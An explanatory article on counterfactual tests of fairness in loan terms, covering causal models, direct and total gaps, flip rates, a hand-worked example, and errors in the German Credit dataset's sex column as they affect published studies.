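# Swapping loan terms between groups: counterfactual tests of fairness in lending

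## How the method works and what it assumes

Counterfactual testing of loan terms is a statistical method for checking whether a lender treats different groups of borrowers alike in the amount, duration and price of the loans it grants. An analyst uses records of past loans to estimate what terms each borrower would have received as a member of another group, and whether the borrower would have repaid under those terms. The method belongs to algorithmic fairness, the study of how predictive models treat different groups of people. Its tools come from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would happen if something changed.

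A bank that approves a loan also sets its amount, duration, instalments and interest rate. Those terms can affect whether the borrower repays, because at a given income, a larger loan leaves less money to spare in a bad month. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) points out that many fairness studies nevertheless list the loan amount and duration among the applicant's own characteristics, next to income and savings, which treats the lender's decisions as facts about the borrower. A bank could approve men and women at identical rates and still give one group worse loans. If the worse terms then cause defaults, the bank's records will make that group look risky.

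### Four variables and the arrows between them

The method uses four variables. S is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which lenders may not discriminate. X is the covariates, facts about the applicant such as income, savings and job history. Z is the loan terms, which technical papers call the "treatment." Y is the outcome, usually 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default.

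Majumdar and colleagues connect the four in a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A may help to cause B:

- S → X, S → Z and S → Y
- X → Z and X → Y
- Z → Y

If the protected attribute S is sex, S → X covers whatever makes men's and women's finances differ before they apply for a loan, such as unequal pay. X → Z is ordinary underwriting, in which higher earners get larger loans. S → Z is the lender offering different terms to a man and a woman with the same finances. X → Y and Z → Y are the effects of finances and loan terms on repayment. S → Y allows for a difference in repayment that neither finances nor terms account for. Majumdar and colleagues include that arrow mainly for other fields, such as health care. Any arrow in the graph may turn out to have no effect.

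Sex can therefore affect the loan terms directly (S → Z) or through the applicant's finances (S → X → Z). Either way, the loan terms can then affect repayment.

### Swapping the attribute, then the terms

The test has two parts. In the attribute swap, the analyst estimates the terms an applicant would have received had S been different. In the term swap, the analyst estimates the same applicant's outcome under those terms.

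When a counterfactual test changes an applicant's sex, the tester must also decide whether to change other details, such as income. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, give the example of a 27-year-old man with a gross income of 65,000 who has a 60 percent chance of getting a loan. He could be compared with a woman of the same age and income. But they note that sex influences job opportunities, so the same person as a woman would probably not have had that income.

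The attribute swap therefore comes in two versions. Write s, x and z for the borrower's actual attribute, covariates and terms, and s′ for the other value of the attribute. X(s′) is the covariates the borrower would have had under s′. Z(s′, x) is the terms the lender would have set for this borrower under s′ with covariates x. The direct gap is the change in terms when only the protected attribute changes:

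Z(s′, x) − z

The total gap is the change in terms when the covariates also shift to what they would have been:

Z(s′, X(s′)) − z

Majumdar and colleagues average these differences over a group of borrowers and call the results "direct treatment disparity" and "total treatment disparity."

The direct gap can be zero even when a lender discriminates by proxy. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) makes this objection for credit decisions, noting that zip code correlates with race because of residential segregation and that some employment sectors are made up mostly of one sex. A lender that sets terms by zip code can pass a test that changes the applicant's race but not the zip code. The total gap includes such effects, but it also attributes to the lender every difference in pay and wealth that existed before the application, including differences that affect how large a loan the applicant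 can afford.

For the term swap, the analyst puts the imagined terms into the repayment equation and leaves everything else about the borrower unchanged, even when the terms come from the total gap. For a woman, this estimates what would have happened if she had kept her own salary but received the loan the bank would have given her as a man. The flip rate is the share of borrowers whose outcome would change, from default to repayment or the reverse. Majumdar and colleagues report it separately for borrowers who defaulted and borrowers who repaid. They regard a gap in terms as potentially discriminatory when the actual terms led to bad outcomes and the swapped terms would have led to better ones.

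An analyst can also swap loan terms without swapping attributes. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) uses an alternative set of interest rates that Gopal and colleagues had proposed to address unfairness in the rates of the American online lender LendingClub. For each loan, it predicts whether the borrower would have repaid in full or the lender would have written off the debt under those rates, and when. The analyst can use these predictions to reconstruct the loan's cash flows and return.

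### A calculation by hand

To get from the graph to numbers, the analyst needs a structural causal model: a set of equations showing how each variable follows from its causes and from unobserved factors. The unobserved factors stand for whatever makes two people with the same recorded causes come out differently, such as a talent for negotiating. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, set out the standard procedure, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

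1. Infer the unobserved factors from the records of this particular person. Pearl's name for this step is abduction.
2. Change the variable in question, by replacing its equation with the new value.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the changed variable, keeping the unobserved factors at the values inferred in step 1.

Because the unobserved factors stay put, the result concerns one person and not the average member of the other group.

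Suppose that a bank's lending follows three equations, with S = 0 for a woman, S = 1 for a man, and income X and loan amount Z in thousands:

X = 30 + 6S + u

Z = 2 + 0.2X + S + v

log-odds of repayment = 0.1X − 0.2Z

Here u and v are the unobserved factors. Men earn 6 more than women on average. The bank lends an extra 0.2 for each extra 1 of income, and it lends a man 1 more than a woman with the same income. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so zero means an even chance of repayment and higher numbers mean a better chance. Higher income raises the chance of repayment, and a larger loan lowers it.

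A woman has an income of 30 and a loan of 9. Her income equation, 30 = 30 + 0 + u, gives u = 0. Her loan equation, 9 = 2 + 6 + 0 + v, gives v = 1, so her loan is slightly larger than the formula alone would predict. If S changes to 1 and her income stays at 30, the loan becomes 2 + 6 + 1 + 1 = 10, a direct gap of 1. If her income changes with S, it becomes 36 and the loan becomes 2 + 7.2 + 1 + 1 = 11.2, a total gap of 2.2. The difference of 1.2 between the gaps comes from unequal incomes. The term swap puts each of these loans into the repayment equation along with her actual income.

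| Loan terms | Loan | Her income | Log-odds | Repayment probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | 9 | 30 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| After the direct swap | 10 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| After the total swap | 11.2 | 30 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

If the analyst had also raised her income to 36 in the repayment equation, the probability would have been 0.80 and the larger loan would have looked harmless, but 0.80 is the probability for someone with a higher income than hers.

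The calculation can also start with a man who has the same u and v as the woman, an income of 36 and a loan of 11.2. As a woman, he would have received 10.2 under the direct swap, raising his repayment probability from 0.80 to 0.83, or 9 under the total swap, raising it to 0.86. So this bank lends women less than men, partly for no financial reason, and its larger loans to men make them more likely to default. It is harder to judge whether the bank has wronged the woman, because the repayment probability leaves out what the extra money would have been worth to her.

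Estimating flips from repayment probabilities requires a further assumption. Suppose the woman repaid her loan of 9, and we want to know whether she would have repaid 11.2. Her luck might be a single draw between 0 and 1 that stays the same whatever the loan, with repayment if the draw falls below her repayment probability. Since she repaid, her draw is below 0.77, and she would fail on the larger loan only if it is between 0.68 and 0.77, which has a chance of about 11 percent. Alternatively, a different loan might bring a fresh draw, in which case her chance of failing would be 32 percent. Both accounts imply the same repayment rate at every loan size, in past records and in any experiment. Kusner and colleagues make the general point that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable," even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the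 same observations. A flip rate is therefore more speculative than the net change in the repayment rate, which in this example is a fall of about 9 points under both accounts.

### What has to be true

The method assumes that the arrows in the causal graph point the right way. Suppose the bank's file shows each borrower's income at the end of the loan instead of at the application. A heavy loan may have pushed some borrowers into extra shifts, so the terms partly caused the income, and an analyst who draws an arrow from income to terms (X → Z) has the relation backwards. Majumdar and colleagues treat all the covariates as one block and all the terms as another, so they need to know only the order of the blocks, not the arrows inside them. Drawing a defensible graph is still hard. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) cites a review by Alves and colleagues of 414 articles from 2013 to 2024,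 which found no study that had applied counterfactual fairness to real credit data. The review attributed this to the difficulty of specifying the graph.

The method assumes that there are no hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that influence two of the variables and so distort the estimated effect of one on the other. Suppose a loan officer lends 3 more to applicants with good references, good references also add 0.6 to the log-odds of repayment, and the file omits references. The extra 3 lowers the log-odds by 0.6, and the references raise them by the same amount. If nothing else differs between the applicants, large and small loans show the same repayment rate, and the analyst wrongly concludes that loan size does not matter. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives a hiring example with invented figures in which the distortion is even larger. Employers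 hire about 6 percent of applicants with a criminal conviction and 5 percent of those without. If convictions had been assigned at random, the rates would have been 3.5 and 12.5 percent. Sex affects both convictions and hiring, and this masks a strong preference for applicants without convictions.

The problem is usually more serious for an outside auditor than for a bank studying its own loans, because the bank can in principle see everything it used to set the terms. Majumdar and colleagues adopt the bank's point of view and leave the auditor's case to future work. They add that unrecorded factors that affect the covariates do not change the total gap but could distort the direct gap, which requires holding X fixed. In the worked example, a woman with an income of 36 has u = 6, while a man with the same income has u = 0. If u includes something the loan officer can see but the file lacks,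 such as a family business, then comparing the two at equal income mixes the effect of sex with the effect of the business.

The method assumes overlap, which means that similar applicants in the data must have received the terms that the analyst imagines. If nobody with an income near 30 ever had a loan above 10, the probability of 0.68 at a loan of 11.2 is an extrapolation. Majumdar and colleagues consider overlap a reasonable assumption, and they show that the loan terms of men and women in their data cover much the same range. That isn't enough for the term swap, because the ranges can match even if low earners of either sex never receive large loans.

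The gaps describe the lender's conduct only if the lender chose the terms. If a bank granted every request in full, but women asked for smaller loans because they were buying cheaper cars, its records could look exactly like those of a bank that cuts women's loans. Majumdar and colleagues assume that the lender controls the terms. Where this holds, a bank can check the predictions by offering the swapped terms to a small group of borrowers.

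**Outcomes for granted loans only.** Nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Suppose the bank in the example lends only to people with an income of at least 36. A man qualifies with u = 0, but a woman needs u = 6, so female borrowers have higher u on average than male borrowers, even though u is unrelated to sex among all applicants. Equations fitted only to borrowers will understate the income difference between the sexes, and therefore the total gap. People the bank rejected because of their sex are missing from the data.

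The test requires "had she been a man" to describe a definite situation. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that the analyst has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world. In lending, the phrase could mean that she ticked a different box on the application form, which fits the direct gap, or that she had been male from birth, with different schooling and a different career, which fits the total gap. Some scholars doubt that anyone can swap sex or race at all. Kusner and colleagues treat such a swap as shorthand for a set of more specific changes.

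### Where the idea came from

Kusner and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness in 2017 as a standard for predictions and yes-or-no decisions. They define a decision as fair to an individual if it would have been the same in a world where that individual belonged to a different demographic group. In their loan example, a prejudiced employer turns an applicant down because of race, and the applicant, without a job, defaults on a loan. Race has helped to cause the default, so even a lender who could foresee every default perfectly would break the standard by acting on that knowledge. The lender should instead rely on factors that the protected attribute does not cause, which reduces accuracy. On records of 21,790 law students, Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades with a typical error of 0.873 when they used every feature, including race and sex, and 0.918 or 0.929 when they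 used only inferred factors independent of both.

Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness amounts to a much simpler rule, demographic parity, which requires that decisions not differ between groups on average. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. According to the original counterfactual fairness paper, parity follows if the analyst can recover the unobserved factors exactly from the data, but need not follow otherwise. In the worked example, the average man's loan exceeds the average woman's by 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.2, which is the total gap. Comparing averages gives the average total gap without a causal model, as long as nothing else influences both sex and loans and the file covers all applicants. The analyst needs the model to separate out the direct gap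 and to work out each person's terms for the term swap.

Other researchers objected that counterfactual fairness rules out too much. Nabi and Shpitser proposed defining discrimination as the effect of the protected attribute along disallowed paths in the graph, chosen by people who know the field. In support, they cited a 1996 opinion in which an American appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race and "everything else had been the same." Applied to loan terms, this test measures the direct gap. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) considers graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had lower admission rates because they applied more often to competitive departments. The paper treats the path through department choice as fair. Its method infers each person's unobserved factors, removes the part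 of each variable that came through an unfair path, and uses the rest for the decision. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) shows that counting every path as unfair gives the original standard of counterfactual fairness. The direct and total gaps are therefore the two ends of a range of choices about which paths are unfair.

All of this work concerned a single prediction or decision. In *Fairness Beyond Binary Decisions*, Kanubala, Valera and Gupta (2024) split the features that earlier credit studies had used into applicant characteristics X and loan terms Z, which placed the terms between the applicant and the outcome in the graph. They divided the total gap into a direct and an indirect part. They measured the direct part at the swapped covariates, as Z(s′, X(s′)) − Z(s, X(s′)), while the later definition by Majumdar and colleagues uses the borrower's own covariates.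 Both definitions give 1 in the worked example, but they differ if the lender's unequal treatment of men and women is proportional to income instead of a flat sum. Suppose the bank lends men 0.25 for each 1 of income and women 0.2, with no flat extra for men. For the woman with an income of 30, the direct gap is 1.5 at her own income and 1.8 at the income of 36 she would have had as a man. When Kanubala and colleagues tried the method on a set of German loan records, they assumed linear equations without such interactions, so the two definitions agree there.

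## German Credit: the first study, with a linear model

Kanubala and colleagues wanted to know whether unequal loan terms affect repayment. Earlier research had mostly studied the terms but not their effect on repayment. They cite Agier and Szafarz, whose 2013 article on microfinance found no significant difference between men's and women's approval rates but a substantial difference in loan amounts.

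They used German Credit for their own test, a file of 1,000 loans from a bank in southern Germany. Each row describes one borrower and one loan, labeled good or bad. They took sex as the protected attribute, the amount and duration as the loan terms, and the label as the outcome. They assumed linear equations with additive noise. Such equations add the same quantity to every man's loan, whatever his other characteristics, so one number describes the gap for everyone.

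### Splitting the gap

To divide the total gap, Kanubala and colleagues insert an intermediate step between a woman's actual terms and the terms she would have received as a man. At this step her finances have already changed to what they would have been, but the bank still treats her as a woman. The indirect part is the change from her actual terms to this step, and the direct part is the change from this step to a man's terms. These are the estimates for a swap from woman to man, with the effect on repayment in the last column:

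| | Duration | Amount | Log-odds of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct part | 0.068 | 0.174 | −0.041 |
| Indirect part | 0.094 | 0.059 | −0.053 |
| Total gap | 0.162 | 0.232 | −0.094 |

The duration and amount columns are not in months or marks, but Kanubala and colleagues also give the total effects as percentages. Treating women as men raises the duration by 10 percent and the amount by 20 percent. Treating men as women lowers the duration by 9 percent and the amount by 16 percent. About three quarters of the gap in amount is direct, while more than half of the gap in duration comes through the borrowers' other characteristics. The indirect effect on amount is the least certain estimate, at 0.059 with a standard deviation of 0.035.

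Majumdar and colleagues, a group that includes all three researchers from the 2024 study, instead measure the direct part using the borrower's own finances. Outside linear models, the two definitions can give different answers on whether a bank discriminated directly. Suppose a bank lends everyone 2,000 plus 20% of their income, and lends an extra 2,000 to men with incomes of 35,000 or more. A woman with an income of 30,000 receives 8,000. As a man she would have earned 36,000 and received 11,200, a total gap of 3,200. A woman earning 36,000 would have received 9,200, so the 2024 definition gives a direct part of 2,000. But a man earning 30,000 also receives 8,000, so the later definition gives a direct part of zero.

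The later definition suits a complaint by this woman, since the bank treats men with her income exactly as it treated her. The 2024 definition detects a rule that would have worked against her if her income had been higher.

### From the coefficient to the odds

The effect measure compares the same person's odds of repayment under two sets of terms. Odds are the probability of repaying divided by the probability of not repaying. If Y(s, x, z) stands for the log-odds of repayment and z′ for the swapped terms, the measure is:

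odds under swapped terms / odds under actual terms = exp[Y(s, x, z′) − Y(s, x, z)]

The borrower's sex and finances are the same on both sides of the subtraction, so in a linear model they cancel, leaving only the change in duration and the change in amount, each multiplied by its coefficient. For a woman who receives a man's terms, the sum is −0.094. Since exp(−0.094) is about 0.91, her odds fall by 9 percent. For a man who receives a woman's terms, the sign reverses, and exp(0.094) is about 1.10, so his odds rise by 10 percent.

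The two percentages therefore express the same estimate in opposite directions, so the second adds no evidence. The direct part of the gap alone multiplies a woman's odds by exp(−0.041), or 0.96, and the indirect part alone multiplies them by exp(−0.053), or 0.95. Together they multiply her odds by 0.91, as before.

A 9 or 10 percent change in the odds changes the probability only slightly. In the file, 70 percent of loans are good, so the odds of repayment are 2.33. Lowering the odds by 9 percent gives a repayment probability of 68 percent, and raising them by 10 percent gives 72 percent.

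Kanubala and colleagues conclude that men were the group harmed. Men received more money and more time to repay it, which looks like preferential treatment, but these terms made them less likely to repay. The paper adds that a longer loan often means more interest over its life and a higher risk of default. It misstates how to read the odds ratio, though, saying that the imagined person is the one wronged whenever the ratio exceeds 1. Under that rule, the men's ratio of 1.10 would make women the victims. The formula supports the paper's conclusion, because a ratio above 1 means that the actual borrower would have done better on the other group's terms.

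As in the earlier worked example, the odds don't account for what the extra money was worth to the borrower. In a linear model, the verdict also depends entirely on the sign of one number. If larger and longer loans reduce repayment, the group that receives them must count as the harmed one.

### What the file contains

The bank made the loans between 1973 and 1975. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of datasets used in fairness research, ranks German Credit among the three most used and says researchers created it to study computer-assisted credit decisions. The dataset covers only people who received a loan. A loan counts as good if the borrower paid every instalment on time, so calling a bad loan a "default" is imprecise, because the borrower may have repaid it late.

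None of the 21 columns in the corrected version of the file, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), gives the borrower's income, the interest rate or the amount the borrower asked for, all of which a study of loan terms needs. Income probably affects both the size of a loan and the chance of repaying it, so it is a likely hidden confounder. Without the amount requested, nobody can check whether men got larger loans because the bank chose to lend them more or because they asked for more.

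According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, an online archive of datasets, even the actual loan amounts are unknown, because someone applied an unknown transformation to them before release. The transformation preserved their order, so a loan with a higher recorded amount was larger, but one recorded as 20 percent larger than another may not have been 20 percent larger in money. If the recorded amounts were proportional to the square roots of the actual ones, for example, it would have been 44 percent larger.

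The popular version of the file also has coding mistakes that the repository calls "severe errors". Its column for foreign workers has yes and no reversed, so more than 95 percent of the borrowers appear to be foreigners. It describes the instalment rate as a numerical percentage of disposable income, but the original codes, which the University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen* reproduces, are bands in descending order: 1 means 35 percent or more, and 4 means less than 20 percent. An analyst who relies on the popular description will therefore mistake the lowest instalment rates for the highest.

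The Hamburg document also gives the distribution of good and bad loans by duration and amount, which allows a rough check on the linear model. Of the loans for a year or less, 21 percent were bad, compared with 52 percent of those for more than three years, which fits the finding that longer loans reduce repayment. The relation with amount is less regular. Between 1,000 and 5,000 recorded marks, a range that covers about seven in ten borrowers, the share of bad loans stays between 25 and 27 percent. Above 10,000 marks it is 60 percent, though only 40 loans are that large. These raw rates hold nothing else fixed, but they suggest that a linear equation may associate modest increases in loan size with a drop in repayment that occurs only among very large loans.

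### Three hundred bad loans

Bad loans make up 30 percent of the sample, far more than in the bank's actual lending. They were oversampled, which is common when defaults are rare and the aim is to learn what predicts them.

Oversampling bad loans distorts the odds ratio less than the probabilities. In a logistic model, like the one Kanubala and colleagues use for repayment, adding extra bad loans shifts everyone's log-odds by the same constant, which cancels when one log-odds is subtracted from another. The odds ratio of 0.91 could therefore hold for the bank's real loans, but the fall in repayment probability from 70 to 68 percent could not. If 95 percent of those loans were good, the same ratio would lower the repayment probability from 95 to about 94.5 percent.

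The equations for the loan terms have no such protection. Suppose that half of a bank's men and half of its women receive large loans, and that 5 percent of each sex default. Among women, large and small loans default equally often. Among men, 8 percent of large loans and 2 percent of small loans default. If an analyst draws a sample in which 30 percent of the loans are bad, the extra bad loans to men are mostly large. In the sample, 58 percent of men have large loans but only 50 percent of women do, although the bank treated the sexes alike. An analyst who knew the bank's true default rate could correct for this by giving each bad loan less weight.

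### The column for sex

The file has a single column for sex, and it combines sex with marital status. In the popular version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), every code belongs to one sex. In the original German code table, one code covers two groups of different sexes. The Hamburg document lists those two groups separately, with their shares of the good and the bad loans, so it is possible to count the borrowers:

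| Code | Popular label | Original meaning | Borrowers | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Men, divorced or separated | Men, divorced or separated | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | Women, divorced, separated or married | Women, divorced, separated or married | 106 | 34 |
| 2 | Women, divorced, separated or married | Single men | 204 | 75 |
| 3 | Single men | Men, married or widowed | 548 | 146 |
| 4 | Men, married or widowed | Single women | 92 | 25 |

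Grömping documented the errors in a 2019 report, *South German Credit Data: Correcting a Widely Used Data Set*, and the corrected file appeared the same year. The file's description confirms that sex "cannot be recovered" from the column, because single men and non-single women share code 2. R Documentation's *Credit Default Data*, which describes a copy for the statistical software R, likewise labels the category "female-divorced and male-single."

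Under the popular labels, the file has 310 women and 690 men. Two thirds of the people labeled as women are single men, and all 92 single women are labeled as married or widowed men. *Credit Score Data From a South German Bank* (2019), which describes another copy of the same loans, counts 402 women and 598 men. The 402 is the sum of the 92 single women and everyone with code 2. The Hamburg percentages imply 198 women and 802 men.

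The mislabelling creates a gap in default rates between women and men that the original categories do not show. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reports that 35.2 percent of women and 27.7 percent of men in the file are high-risk borrowers, and *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) counts 109 defaults among 310 women and 191 among 690 men, which gives the same rates. Under the original categories, 59 of the 198 women (29.8 percent) and 241 of the 802 men (30.0 percent) had bad loans. Most of the published gap comes from single men, 37 percent of whom had bad loans, compared with 27 percent of married or widowed men.

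The sex column in this file separates single from non-single borrowers much better than it separates women from men. Women make up 34 percent of the people labelled as women and 13 percent of those labelled as men, while single people make up 66 percent of the first group and 13 percent of the second. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* calls experiments that extract sex from this file "noisy at best," which is too mild for a study of loan terms because the errors follow marital status, whereas random errors would shrink any real gap between women and men toward zero.

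Suppose the bank ignored sex but lent 1,000 marks more to anyone who was or had been married, perhaps because of a second income in the household. The people labelled as men would then receive about 525 marks more on average than the people labelled as women, and an attribute swap would wrongly indicate sex discrimination. If the bank instead lent every man 1,000 marks more than every woman and ignored marital status, the gap between the labelled groups would be only about 210 marks. Kanubala and colleagues found larger and longer loans for "men," which is consistent with either policy.

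The problem affects every estimate that swaps sex in this file, including the later ones by Majumdar and colleagues. A better causal model cannot solve it, because it would still have to estimate how the bank treated women from a group that consists mostly of men. The direct gap, the indirect gap and the flip rate all depend on that group. The association between loan terms and repayment is more reliable, because an analyst can estimate it without knowing anyone's sex.

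Researchers have kept using the labels. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) splits the column into attributes for sex and marital status, which makes both wrong. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still uses the popular labels to group the codes into men and women, seven years after the correction.

The corrected file does identify the sex of 690 borrowers, the same people the popular version lists as men. They are 92 single women and 598 men who were or had been married. Sex and marital status coincide in this group, so no method can determine which one explains a difference in loan terms between the women and the men.

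## Home Credit and German Credit: a flexible causal model

The linear model for German Credit added the same sum to every man's loan, whatever his income. A real bank might favour men only at high incomes, or only on long loans. Majumdar and colleagues asked the same question as the 2024 study but replaced its equations with a neural network that can learn such patterns. Their paper appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. They applied the network to German Credit and to a much larger dataset from the consumer lender Home Credit. They also studied American mortgages, where the outcome is whether the applicant accepted the bank's offer.

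### From a record to its unobserved factors

The network is a causal normalizing flow, which Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera introduced in *Causal normalizing flows* (2023). A normalizing flow turns a record into a row of numbers that look like random noise, and it can also turn those numbers back into the record. Training adjusts the network so that the records it generates from random noise have the same distribution as the real ones.

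A causal flow models the variables in causal order, from sex to covariates to loan terms to outcome. The noise value for the loan terms therefore depends only on the terms, the covariates and sex. It stands for whatever made this borrower's terms differ from those of other borrowers with the same sex and covariates.

For a single loan term, the noise value is equivalent to a position in a ranking. Suppose that women with an income of 30 have loans spread evenly from 6 to 10, and men with the same income have loans spread evenly from 6 to 14. A woman's loan of 8.8 is larger than 70 percent of the women's loans. The flow changes it to 11.6, which is larger than 70 percent of the men's loans. It changes a woman's loan of 6.4 to 6.8. A linear model would raise both loans by 2, the difference between the group averages.

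This flexibility requires assuming that a borrower would have the same rank among people of the other sex as she has among her own. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* points out that any single continuous variable can be described by such ranks, and that this does not make rank a real cause of anything. A woman who ranks high among women because she bargains well might have ranked lower among men.

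With several loan terms at once, even the borrower's position becomes ambiguous. Majumdar and colleagues treat all the terms as one block and make no assumption about which term causes which. Suppose that amount and duration are unrelated among women but have a correlation of 0.6 among men. Consider a woman whose loan is one standard deviation above average in amount and average in duration. If the network works through the amount first, her male counterpart has the same amount and a duration 0.6 standard deviations above average. If it works through the duration first, he has an amount 0.8 standard deviations above average and an average duration. Both networks reproduce the records equally well. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that earlier work guaranteed a unique answer for several variables at once only under extra conditions.

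Repayment is also difficult to model because a flow needs smooth, invertible equations, and a yes-or-no outcome does not have one. The study's code therefore has the network produce a number for repayment and rounds it down to 0 or 1. The method keeps the borrower's noise value for repayment the same under the new terms. This assumes that her luck would not change, which records of past loans cannot confirm.

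### Three swaps with one network

The woman in the earlier worked example had an income of 30 and a loan of 9, with unobserved factors u = 0 for income and v = 1 for the loan. A flow that had learned that bank's equations would recover both factors from her record, along with a third factor for repayment.

For the total swap, the analyst changes her sex, keeps all the other factors and runs the network backwards. This gives an income of 36 and a loan of 11.2.

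The direct swap has to keep her income at 30, and changing her sex alone would raise it. So the analyst runs the network forwards again on a man with an income of 30, to find the u that such a man would need. The answer is −6. With this value, her own v and the sex set to male, the network returns an income of 30 and a loan of 10. In symbols, with T for the network and T⁻¹ for its reverse:

z′ = T⁻¹(u_S′, û_X, u_Z, u_Y), where û_X is the part of T(s′, x) that belongs to the covariates

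Existing causal flows handled one intervention at a time. The direct swap requires two interventions in causal order, first on sex and then on the covariates, so Majumdar and colleagues wrote a new procedure for it.

For the term swap, the analyst restores her own sex and u, then finds the v that would give a woman with her income the imagined loan. For a loan of 11.2, v is 3.2. The analyst then runs the network backwards with this v and her original repayment factor to get her outcome under the new loan.

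The flip rates follow from the term swap. For borrowers of sex s whose actual outcome was y:

TTD-E(s, y) = the share whose outcome differs from y under the terms from the total swap

DTD-E(s, y) = the share whose outcome differs from y under the terms from the direct swap

Each measure therefore yields four numbers, one each for female defaulters, female repayers, male defaulters and male repayers. The denominators differ, which affects how the results should be read.

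### Gaps and flips in the two files

Home Credit released its file in 2018 for a competition on Kaggle, a data science website. The 2025 preprint of the study describes 98,859 loans, after the removal of rows with missing values, and 14 columns. The loan terms are the amount of credit and the annuity, which is the regular payment. In German Credit they are the amount, the duration and the instalment rate, though the preprint found no gap in the instalment rate. These are the results of Majumdar and colleagues, with median gaps in the units that they give, rupees for Home Credit and marks for German Credit:

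| Swap | Change in amount | Change in annuity or duration | Defaulters who would repay | Repayers who would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit, women as men, total | +7,834 | +1,005 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| Home Credit, women as men, direct | −797 | +708 | 0.22% | 0.08% |
| Home Credit, men as women, total | −6,779 | −957 | 2.46% | 0.05% |
| Home Credit, men as women, direct | +857 | −605 | 1.36% | 0.08% |
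| German Credit, women as men, total | +272 | +1.15 months | 4.25% | 2.70% |
| German Credit, women as men, direct | +133 | +0.42 months | 4.25% | 1.35% |
| German Credit, men as women, total | −238 | −0.87 months | 12.33% | 0.97% |
| German Credit, men as women, direct | −190 | −0.58 months | 12.33% | 0.48% |

They conclude that women get worse loan terms that their repayment doesn't justify, and that men's terms, which seem better, harm men by causing some of them to default.

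The amounts in Home Credit are small relative to the loans. The paper's estimates of the bank's losses imply average loans of well over 560,000 rupees, so women who received men's terms would get less than 1.5 percent more credit. The direct gap has the opposite sign. A woman treated as a man with her characteristics would get slightly less credit and have a higher regular payment, so the lender gave women slightly better terms than comparable men.

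The preprint's table had the same signs, but its text reversed them. According to the text, women received smaller loans and higher annuities because of their sex alone, which suggested higher interest rates. The conference paper omits this claim. A larger loan with a smaller payment could reflect either a longer term or a lower interest rate, and the 14 columns include neither.

The choice of columns also affects what the total gap means. The preprint used the columns that best predicted default, which include the type of the borrower's income, such as a salary or a pension, but not its amount. They also include the price of the goods the borrower wants to buy, as a covariate. When the analyst swaps a woman's sex, the total gap lets that price change to what a man would have spent. If men buy more expensive goods on credit, they will get larger loans even from a lender that finances every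 purchase on identical terms. The direct gap holds the price fixed, and the women's shortfall in credit disappears.

Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether fair approvals would remove the gaps. They trained a predictor to satisfy equalized odds, meaning it makes mistakes at the same rates for men and women, and repeated the test on the loans it would have approved. The total gap in credit for women rose from 7,834 to 8,607 rupees in Home Credit and fell from 272 to 190 marks in German Credit. An approval rule changes who gets a loan but not the amounts the bank set, so there was little reason to expect the gaps to close.

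### Nine men out of 73

The paper gives the flip rates as percentages without counts, but German Credit is small enough to narrow down the counts from the decimals. The preprint describes using 80 percent of the data for training, 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing. A test set of 100 loans would contain about 19 defaulting men, each accounting for about 5 percentage points, so it could not produce a rate of 12.33 percent. The smallest counts that fit are nine of 73 defaulting men and two of 207 repaying men, which suggests a test set of about 400 loans. With only 73 defaulting men, sampling error alone means their true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 22 percent.

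The preprint had reported 8.0 percent and 1.0 percent. Those figures are close to 15 of 191 defaulting men and five of 499 repaying men, where 191 and 499 are the totals for everyone labeled as a man in the popular version of the file. To illustrate the harm to men, the conference paper cites the 9.1 percent of defaulting men approved by the equalized-odds predictor who would have repaid on women's terms. That percentage would match two men out of 22, and the 4.54 percent for the direct swap would match one out of 22.

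Among the 280 men, nine would change from default to repayment (12.33 percent of defaulters) and two from repayment to default (0.97 percent of repayers). The first percentage is more than twelve times the second, but that ratio overstates the benefit relative to the harm because there are far more repayers than defaulters. The net gain of seven men would raise the repayment rate from 73.9 to 76.4 percent. The preprint's rates imply a smaller gain of about 1.4 points. For women on men's terms, the rates are consistent with two of 47 defaulters changing to repayment and two of 74 repayers changing to default, a net change of zero.

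The file has far more bad loans than the bank had, so the gain does not carry over to its actual lending. If 5 percent of men defaulted and the two flip rates stayed the same, women's terms would lower men's repayment rate by 0.3 points. A network trained on a sample with few bad loans would probably flip far fewer repaying men, so this figure is not a forecast either.

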